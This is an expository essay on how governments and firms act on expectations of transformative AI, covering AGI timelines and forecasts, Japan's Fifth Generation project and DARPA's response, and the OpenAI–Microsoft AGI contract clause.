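# How governments and firms act on expectations of transformative AI before it arrives

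## What governments and firms expect, and why they act early

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI has not done this yet, but governments, companies and investors already act on the expectation that it will. They build data centres for models that nobody has trained yet, ban the sale of advanced chips to rival countries, keep research secret, and write laws and contracts about systems that may arrive soon, much later or never. These are anticipatory actions, in which a government or firm gives something up now because of a capability that does not yet exist.

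### The terms, and the dispute over whether AGI is here

The word "transformative" describes AI's effects. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents an economic model of how households behave before transformative AI arrives. It follows Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone in defining "transformative" as "practically irreversible change" that reaches most important aspects of life, with a widespread rise in productivity as one key sign.

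Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) notes that most definitions share human-level performance on valuable tasks, a general scope and some autonomy. They differ on how many tasks, which humans to compare with, and at what price. The panel survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) specifies all three. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full range of human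 cognitive abilities. A machine could do most office work and still fail his test for this. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

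People disagree about whether AGI has arrived partly because current systems are so uneven. By September 2026 AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, though the proof still awaits formal validation; *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes AI as arguably already beyond human level in mathematics. In Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis says that systems do not keep learning from experience, lose track of long exchanges and still make basic logical mistakes. Whether AGI is here therefore depends on whether one judges AI by its best performances or requires it to be able to do every occupation. Henry Papadatos of the French organisation SaferAI thinks the term made sense when AI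 only played chess or Go, but means less now that systems are already fairly general, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relayed his view from the Guardian.

### How far the forecasts diverge

A timeline is a forecast, ideally a probability distribution, of when a given capability will arrive. The most recent timelines lie more than twenty years apart. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised their estimates on 10 November. The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting geopolitical events. In between stand Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, and the developers' own statements, one of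 which appears in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Who, and when in 2026 | What would arrive | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI researchers that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best humans working without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
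| OpenAI, in The Indian Express | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | By March 2028 | A target, not a forecast |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide, October | AGI as human-level cognition | 2028 or 2029 | None given |
| Metaculus users, July | "Weakly general AI"; then a "first general AI system", which must also be able to assemble a model car | August 2028; October 2032 | None given |
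| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May | AGI as defined above, once most panelists agree that it exists | Median 2050; a quarter by 2039, three quarters by 2065 | If it happens before 2100, to which they give 80% |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | Median 2047 | The same |

The panel's dates assume that AGI comes this century, which the experts give an 80% chance. Someone who held exactly the median views would therefore put the chance of AGI at about 20% by 2039 and about 40% (half of 80%) by 2050.

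The AI Futures Project's November revision rests mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It estimated that benchmark scores there had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4%. They then extrapolated in several ways to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Their own model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a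 median of February 2027, while extrapolating the productivity growth reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. These methods rely on much the same evidence from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent.

Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the extrapolations altogether. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where tasks are messier than in benchmarks, he finds that the tasks AI can complete are far shorter than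 the forecasts imply and that the gap is growing. But Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published the same kind of detail, and METR's report covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they looked at.

The developers' dates have moved too. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis spoke of five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 in October, though The Free Press Journal notes that outlets differ on his earlier figures. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, which it calls dramatic acceleration. Its threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI's automation of that research as a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet"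 this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as a sign that Anthropic has already crossed it.

Some forecasts can't be tested. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". He did not define it, as Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, so nobody will be able to say in a year whether he was right.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the last eighteen months. Todd compared predictions with results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In December 2024, more than a thousand published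 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize. Todd had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also scores his own forecasts and finds that he mostly erred by expecting slower progress.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, reports a worse record, with only one success among five settled predictions. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five cases are very few, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, but the two records are compatible. Forecasters mostly underestimated test scores and revenue, and some prominent people overestimated how soon AI would replace workers. By Todd's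 account, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP and employment by now.

The most closely graded forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By August the AI Futures Project had raised this estimate to 70–90%. The scenario was less accurate about human reactions. It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not appear to have happened, and its largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. These errors are discouraging for the study of anticipatory action, which concerns how governments and the public respond.

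The group's own dates have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the larger jump came in November. A government planning a power station around these dates would have revised its plans three times in a year. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, concludes that none seems especially reliable and that their forecasts neither establish nor rule out an early arrival.

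### Four reasons to act before arrival

Uncertainty of this size does not by itself justify waiting. Suppose a step costs C today and brings a benefit B only if the capability arrives in time, which has probability p. The step is worth taking on average if p × B is greater than C. If the benefit would be ten times the cost, the step is worth taking at any probability above 10%, so a sceptic who estimates 15% and an enthusiast who estimates 60% should both take it. If the benefit would be only three times the cost, the threshold rises to about 33%, and only the enthusiast should take it. This calculation leaves out how rivals respond, which matters for several of the reasons that follow.

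**A prize for coming first.** People queue overnight outside a shop that has ten cheap televisions, although they could come at opening time if nobody else queued. First-mover advantage is the extra gain to whoever develops a technology first, compared with coming second. In its extreme form it becomes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. Maresca models a household version. When AI takes over a job, the wages go to whoever controls the AI, and if the wealthy get more of that control, every household has a reason to save harder beforehand. But they all do so, their efforts cancel out, and everyone has given up consumption for no gain in relative position. The result depends on his assumption that the total supply of AI labour is fixed. If owners can simply make more of it, coming first is worth less. (Models of races between states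 add the danger that competitors neglect safety.)

Long lead times are one reason governments and firms act early. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, and regulators need time to hire people who understand what they are regulating. If a plant takes four years to build and might be needed in two, waiting for proof of the need guarantees that it will be late. But a plant started now could also be finished long before it is needed. Zvi concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback for a later date.

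**Fear of a rival's future strength.** A state that fears a rival's future strength may restrict exports or, at worst, launch a preventive attack, using force or sabotage now to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. A shopkeeper acts on the same fear when he objects to a planned supermarket across the road, because he will have little power to bargain once it opens. One reason bargaining may fail is the commitment problem, in which the side that will be stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength.

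Acting early can preserve option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. A traveller who may have to cancel pays extra for a refundable ticket for the same reason. Similarly, a government that trains inspectors or requires developers to report on their models can impose strict rules later or decide that it does not need them. Option value can also be a reason to hold back. A company that puts its capital into specialised buildings can no longer spend it on something else, so trying to be first often conflicts with staying flexible.

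### Beliefs that change what they predict

These reasons can hold even if the expectation is false. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability between states depends on what leaders believe about AGI. Even if an AI-enabled strike that could disarm a nuclear power is a technical fantasy, the fear that a rival is close to one could prompt an attack. In late 2025, after Kokotajlo had moved his dates back, Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its policy, and was rebuilding its economy, around an idea that sound analysis never supported. The forecasts of November 2026 make his confidence about the date look premature, but they don't bear on his other point, that decision-makers committed themselves on the basis of speculation while hearing little dissent.

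Acting on expectations of transformative AI can change when it arrives. Maresca treats the arrival date as unaffected by these actions, but concedes that private research spending and government policy probably affect it, and that both may follow expectations. Marcus suspects that vivid forecasts help AI companies raise money, which they then spend on the race. Forecasts can also slow development. Lifland and colleagues published theirs with an appeal for an industry-wide pause. If developers heeded the appeal, the superhuman researcher would not appear in 2027, but this would not make the forecast wrong, because it assumes no deliberate slowdown. Releasing evidence can also affect the pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing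 that the details might give others "a roadmap" to go faster.

It is unclear whether a faster or slower race would be safer. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competitors have strong reasons to keep their progress secret.

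### Three questions about any early action

An account of what the people involved expected needs to specify a capability, a date and a degree of confidence, preferably using documents from the time. Public statements are weak evidence of expectations because people also use them to persuade. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously.

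Governments and firms may have ordinary reasons for actions that look like preparation for transformative AI. A company whose AI sales are multiplying needs more data centres to serve its present customers, whatever it believes about superintelligence. A government may restrict chip exports because of weapons that already exist. An action is evidence of expectations about transformative AI only to the extent that it goes beyond what these ordinary motives explain, and that extent is usually hard to measure.

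The harm from acting on a mistaken expectation depends on the action and on how the expectation was wrong. If transformative AI arrives ten years late, a trained inspectorate will still be useful, but a building full of chips will have lost most of its value. If it never arrives, a secrecy rule will have slowed ordinary science without any benefit, and an attack on a rival's laboratory will have started a conflict over a technology that nobody was going to build. Some of these losses fall on whoever chose to act, and others on people who had no say in the decision.

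## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Western response, 1981–1993

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) told a conference of Japanese and foreign specialists that it planned to build computers that could reason. The United States, Britain and the European Community soon started similar programmes, partly because they feared that Japan would take over computing. The Japanese machines never found a market. Historians can compare what people expected in this case with what happened, which nobody can yet do for today's expectations of transformative AI.

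### What Japan set out to build

Computer engineers counted four generations of machines, built in turn from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. Japanese firms had mostly followed American and British designs. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, describes the fifth generation as an attempt to leapfrog Western expertise with an entirely new technology. Fifth-generation machines would have many processors working at the same time, and people would program them in logic.

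In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by finding a proof. Suppose the programmer enters the facts that Aiko is Kenji's mother and Kenji is Yumi's father, and the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother. If a user asks who Yumi's grandmother is, the computer searches for someone it can prove fits the rule, and finds Aiko. Each step in the proof is a logical inference. A system that gave legal advice might need millions of them, and many would not depend on one another, so separate processors could work on them at once.

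MITI wanted a prototype that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second, a thousand to ten thousand times as many as the roughly 100,000 a typical workstation could make at the time. The plan allowed three years for early research, four for building the parts and three for assembling a working system. In 1982 the ministry and several computer companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to do the work. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment from 1982 to 1992 at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Estimates for the period to 1994 are slightly less than ¥57 billion.

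Writers disagree about whether MITI meant to win markets. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), writing after the machines had failed commercially, insist in *Japan's technology policy* that industrial competitiveness was never the goal and that the government funded basic research to benefit the international community. Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist who visited ICOT in 1982, described the project at the time as both part of Japan's effort to become a leader in the computer industry and a response to the accusation that Japan exploited foreign knowledge without contributing any. Sharing the research would have served the second aim without ruling out the first, so foreign governments had some reason to see Japan as a competitor.

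### How the Japanese plan helped to win American money

The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) recounts that the pair visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were about to take over artificial intelligence, an American invention, while the United States failed to notice. A magazine text published under their names, *The fifth generation* (Creative Computing, 1984), opens with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu on knowledge as power in war. This framing made a project to build reasoning computers a matter of national strength as well as trade.

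Feigenbaum told a US House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". He recommended the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had long funded his own work, as one of the bodies that could respond. Other computer scientists derided him as "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, suggested a large new research programme in late 1981, just as MITI was unveiling its plan. He thought that advances in chips, computer design and AI were ready for use. In his written proposal of September 1982, he justified the programme's cost by pointing to competition with Japan. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade, and he argued that the same could happen in AI.

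Kahn's director, Robert Cooper, did not think the Japanese project was a major threat. According to Roland and Shiman, both men went to Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later said, adding that he had made the trip specifically to gather material for the argument. The argument worked well in Congress. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, reminded Cooper what Japan had done to the American car industry and recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million DARPA had requested for the first year.

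Cooper may have flattered himself in his later account, since by then it was easy to say he had never believed in the threat. But a May 1983 draft of the proposal replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival, although the purpose of the research had hardly changed. This suggests that DARPA wanted the programme for its own reasons and chose the rival to suit the audience.

### The programmes in America and Europe

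The Strategic Computing Initiative, which Congress approved in December 1983, cost DARPA about $1 billion over ten years, more than twice Ishikawa's figure for the Japanese project. This was in addition to DARPA's existing budget for computer research. Kahn pictured the programme as a pyramid, with better chips at the bottom, then faster computers built from them, then AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. Cooper insisted on adding military products to win over the armed services. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, the Army was to get vehicles that drove themselves, the Navy a program to help it manage battles, and the Air Force a computer assistant for pilots, called the "pilot's associate".

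These promises went far beyond existing technology. The Army's vehicle, for example, was meant to drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres per hour, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back. DARPA's planners estimated that this would require an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist by applying rules) with about 6,500 rules, applying 7,000 per second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second.

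American companies organized their own response. In early 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, called together eighteen industry leaders, who formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Its members would share research on software, computer design and chip packaging, much as Japanese firms did under MITI. Joining cost $150,000 at first and later $1 million, and members put in about $300 million over eight years. Many of them did not want government money because it came with interference, but they did want legal protection because American competition law made such cooperation risky. In 1984 Congress cut by two-thirds the damages that companies in joint research ventures might have to pay.

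Japan invited Britain to join the project, and in October 1981 a delegation of British officials, academics and business people attended the conference and looked into working together. The British computer maker ICL was then negotiating with Fujitsu in order to survive, and those talks suggested that Japanese companies would cooperate only in narrow areas. The delegation decided that Britain should copy the Japanese approach rather than join the project. A committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom, drew up the plan, and the Alvey Programme ran from 1984 to 1990. It paid for research on chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and how people interact with computers. Its basic goal was to reverse the decline of Britain's information technology industry, which the Japanese project had not caused.

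The European Community set up ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology, which again covered more than logical inference. ICL, the French firm Bull and the German firm Siemens founded a joint research centre in Munich, and Sweden opened an institute of computer science in 1985 in response to ICOT. In an American paper from this period (published by the Nautilus Institute, 2012), the author reports almost unanimous agreement that the United States must keep its technical lead for reasons of national security. He or she also thought that the Japanese might have done the world "a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress.

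### What the rivals knew and what they inferred

The Japanese project was public, unlike nuclear fission research during the Second World War. Foreign governments knew its method, schedule and performance targets. ICOT published its research and hosted foreign visitors, some of whom worked there for a year. During his visit, Shapiro invented a programming language that changed the project's direction by inspiring the one ICOT eventually used.

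The expectation that Japan would succeed and then dominate the market was an inference from cars, televisions and memory chips, where Japanese firms had made existing products better or more cheaply. Nobody knew how to make a reasoning computer, so success in memory chips was weak evidence that Japan would be the first to build one. The budget should also have been reassuring, because IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982, over three times what the Japanese project cost in ten years. Kahn wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, which may have been true of a narrow category of research.

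Even people who read the plans could misjudge them, because MITI had described a distant vision along with the work for the next decade. Bibel (1992) observes in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that the public mistook the vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. If Cooper's account is right, DARPA's leaders did not make this mistake. They had visited Japan and judged the project soundly, but they had a budget to win and little reason to correct Congress, and more intelligence about Japan would not have changed that.

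### Why the machines missed their aims

ICOT completed five models of its Parallel Inference Machine, along with a database system, a legal reasoning program and a theorem prover. But ordinary workstations had caught up with the project's special hardware by the time it was ready, and they soon outperformed it. They also ran existing software. Makers of general-purpose processors sold enough of them to fund improvements every year, while ICOT's engineers spent years on designs that had few other uses.

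Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, considers this the press's main concern and perhaps the point on which most people judged ICOT. He says critics could call it naive to try to leapfrog microprocessors that got faster every year, especially as Japanese companies had no experience designing such processors when the project began. He thinks building the inference machines gave them some experience, but that a more conventional design would presumably have done so too.

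Logic programs were also hard to run in parallel. An ordinary logic program tries one rule and, if it leads nowhere, goes back and tries another, which is awkward when many processors are working at once. ICOT's languages therefore used "committed choice", in which a processor that has picked a rule discards the alternatives. This made programs easier to run in parallel, but they could miss answers that followed from their own facts. If a program had one rule for finding grandmothers on the mother's side and another for those on the father's side, it could commit to the wrong rule and miss a grandmother the other would have found. The planners had chosen logic as the link between parallel hardware and intelligent software, but committed choice gave up much of what made logic attractive.

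Bibel still counted it as an achievement that ICOT had used logic as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and he praised the speed gained from parallel processing. He put the project's economic impact in 1992 at "probably close to zero", though he thought a fair economic verdict on basic research would take many more years. MITI's planners were right about parallel hardware, but roughly twenty years too early. Chipmakers turned to parallel designs in the 2000s, when they could no longer make single processors much faster, and AI models now run on chips that do thousands of calculations at once. The planners were wrong to expect machine intelligence to come from proving statements from rules that people wrote down, since these models learn from data.

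The Americans had similar trouble. DARPA cancelled the Army's vehicle and the pilot's associate. Roland and Shiman name computer vision and expert systems as the greatest disappointments, because researchers could not get software to assemble millions of points of light into a reliable picture of a scene, or combine the techniques of expert systems in one general program. DARPA also bought its researchers special computers for LISP, a programming language popular in AI, just as the field was turning to ordinary workstations. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature.

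In December 1984, a year after Congress approved DARPA's programme, Frederick Brooks dissented in a report for the Defense Department. Brooks, who had led the software development for IBM's System 360 computers, doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed. He recommended powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving, and he was right about the hardware.

### What the spending left behind

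The project's most lasting result in Japan may have been its effect on the people who worked on it. Tick, who worked at ICOT in 1987 and 1988, says that it brought together engineers from competing companies, gave them e-mail when few Japanese research groups had it, and put them in contact with universities and foreign scientists. An unusually large share of the engineers earned doctorates, and several became professors. Some changed employers, which was rare in Japan, where people expected to stay with one company for life. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the planning, which gathered the country's leading experts, drew on the best foreign advice, built a consensus and passed the result to industry.

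Both men were writing for an evaluation of the project. Tick, who had held a grant to work at ICOT, calls his own opinions unsubstantiated. He also wonders whether each generation needs a national project of this size to create such networks. He proposed a permanent institute of computer science, which could train people without having to produce advanced products by a deadline.

The American programme produced more that people could use. The Navy got two expert systems for planning and analysis. Work on speech recognition and on understanding written language met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. DARPA also supported MOSIS, which predated the programme and let university researchers submit chip designs electronically and receive the finished chips. Roland and Shiman report, without vouching for it, a claim that DART, software for planning military logistics, helped enough in the 1991 Gulf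 War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI.

Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in their history of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, conclude that it failed to produce machine intelligence but probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme. Their judgement carries some weight because DARPA commissioned the history and then withdrew its support before they had finished. They also find that America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, but Strategic Computing deserves only part of the credit, since private companies did much of the work and the Japanese were pursuing the wrong approach anyway.

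Speech recognition and logistics software would have been worth having even if MITI had never announced its project, but it is less clear that Congress would have paid for them. Kahn had asked for money to strengthen computer research in general, and Cooper judged that he could not sell that without promising military products and delivery dates. The alarm about Japan therefore probably brought useful research more money than it would otherwise have had. But in selling the program, DARPA also committed itself to products that nobody knew how to build.

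Strategic Computing ended in June 1993 with almost no public notice. By then DARPA had moved its attention to high-performance computing, which aimed at faster calculation, and no longer spoke much of machine intelligence. Congressional auditors noticed the change that year, but Congress did not ask for an accounting. As a result, the legislators who had voted for the money out of fear of Japan never had to compare what they had feared with what Japan had built.

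## Contracts and charters written for AGI: OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later made ChatGPT, tried to settle what should happen if AGI arrived, which Congress had not done when it paid for research into machine intelligence in the 1980s. OpenAI's charter, its rules for paying investors and its contract with Microsoft all had terms that would matter once AGI was close or had arrived. By the end of April 2026, it had dropped or rewritten most of these terms.

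Companies often sign contracts about things that do not exist yet. A drug company may promise a small laboratory $50 million if its experimental drug wins approval. Both sides will know if the drug is approved, because a regulator decides under published rules. No regulator certifies AGI, so anyone who makes a contract depend on it has to define it and choose someone to judge whether it has arrived.

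### The charter and the profit cap

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that developers would neglect safety if they were racing each other in the last stage before AGI. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing and start assisting that project. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

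A leading developer that believed this promise could spend longer on safety tests without worrying that OpenAI would use the delay to overtake it. But OpenAI itself would decide which developers counted as value-aligned and how close they were to building AGI, and it left the details to agreements negotiated case by case.

A year later OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment. In an example from TechCrunch, someone who put in $10 million would stop earning at $1 billion. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it owed to investors and staff, so the cap was a plan for sharing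 the proceeds of AGI.

The cap on investors' returns was also meant to make OpenAI more careful. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that without a cap, the company might be tempted to pursue unlimited profit and release something catastrophically dangerous. Investors who have reached the cap gain nothing from a risky release. But with a cap of 100 times their investment, they have the usual reasons to want more profit until OpenAI is enormously successful.

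Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. These agreements made it harder for investors to object if OpenAI chose to help a rival, but gave no rival the right to demand help. OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might change the arrangements "as the world changes".

### What Microsoft stood to lose

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI said that building a product would have distracted it from research, so it would raise money by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. The companies' 36-page contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's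 definition of AGI was just revealed*, which reposts a note from The Verge.

Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, though press accounts differ on how much it would lose. Futurism, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Microsoft would lose access to future products, while heise online's *General artificial intelligence* reports that it would lose access to OpenAI's technologies in general. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would decide this too early.

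Microsoft may have agreed to the clause because it thought AGI unlikely. Suppose the rights to OpenAI's technology after AGI would be worth $100 billion. If Microsoft put the chance of AGI during the contract at 2% and OpenAI put it at 30%, Microsoft would value those rights at $2 billion and OpenAI would value them at $30 billion. Microsoft could then gain by giving them up for anything it valued at more than $2 billion. Nobody has published what the two companies believed in 2019, but the Wall Street Journal's sources described a disagreement of this kind in 2025. Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it. This disagreement also made the clause dangerous for Microsoft, because OpenAI, the more optimistic side, would decide whether AGI had been achieved.

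In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a definition of AGI that was easier to measure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by the news site The Information, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under this agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. The definition thus relied on the profit cap, and Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay it in full.

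Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company might make $100 billion from one popular product that cannot do most jobs, while a system that could do every job might earn little if competitors sold similar ones. The reported terms, which neither company had published, also left some room for judgement. They required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have used a forecast to argue that it had reached AGI before it had earned the money.

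### What the right to judge was worth

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what happens in every circumstance, or if it depends on something that a court cannot check. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts, and his colleagues showed that the right to decide the unsettled cases is valuable in itself and affects how much each side invests.

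Suppose Microsoft earns $10 billion a year from its access to OpenAI's models, and the contract has six years left unless AGI arrives first. The models are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, so a lenient judge would call them AGI after two years and a strict one only after five. Microsoft would earn $20 billion with the lenient judge and $50 billion with the strict one, although the models are the same in both cases. OpenAI would want the lenient judge, because it could sell the same access to someone else. If AGI could be declared only with Microsoft's consent, Microsoft would earn the most by never agreeing, since it would then collect the full $60 billion.

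Suppose Microsoft is deciding whether to spend $25 billion on data centres that will be useful only while it has access. It gains $25 billion with the strict judge and loses $5 billion with the lenient one. If OpenAI decides alone, it could wait until Microsoft has finished the buildings and then threaten to declare AGI unless Microsoft accepts worse terms. Economists call this "hold-up". If Microsoft expects this, it will build less and OpenAI will have less computing power, so the right to judge could harm OpenAI as well as Microsoft.

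Microsoft feared becoming dependent on OpenAI. In an email from April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest $10 billion more, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the more powerful company.) According to GeekWire, he told the court in Musk's lawsuit that the decision to invest was a "one-way door". OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for data centres, and Microsoft would probably have gone to court to challenge an early declaration of AGI.

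### The end of the AGI clause

In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would no longer have the final say on whether it had achieved AGI, and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such claim. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that they did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. The agreement also made the panel's verdict much less consequential, because Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

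In February 2026 the companies said that their definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. Two months later they removed AGI from the terms. The table compares the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025 with those it announced in April 2026. The detail about research methods in the last column comes from OpenAI's statement to the press, reported in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

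| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | OpenAI is winding it down, except where Microsoft needs it to sell products |
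| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, whatever the technology's progress, up to a total cap |

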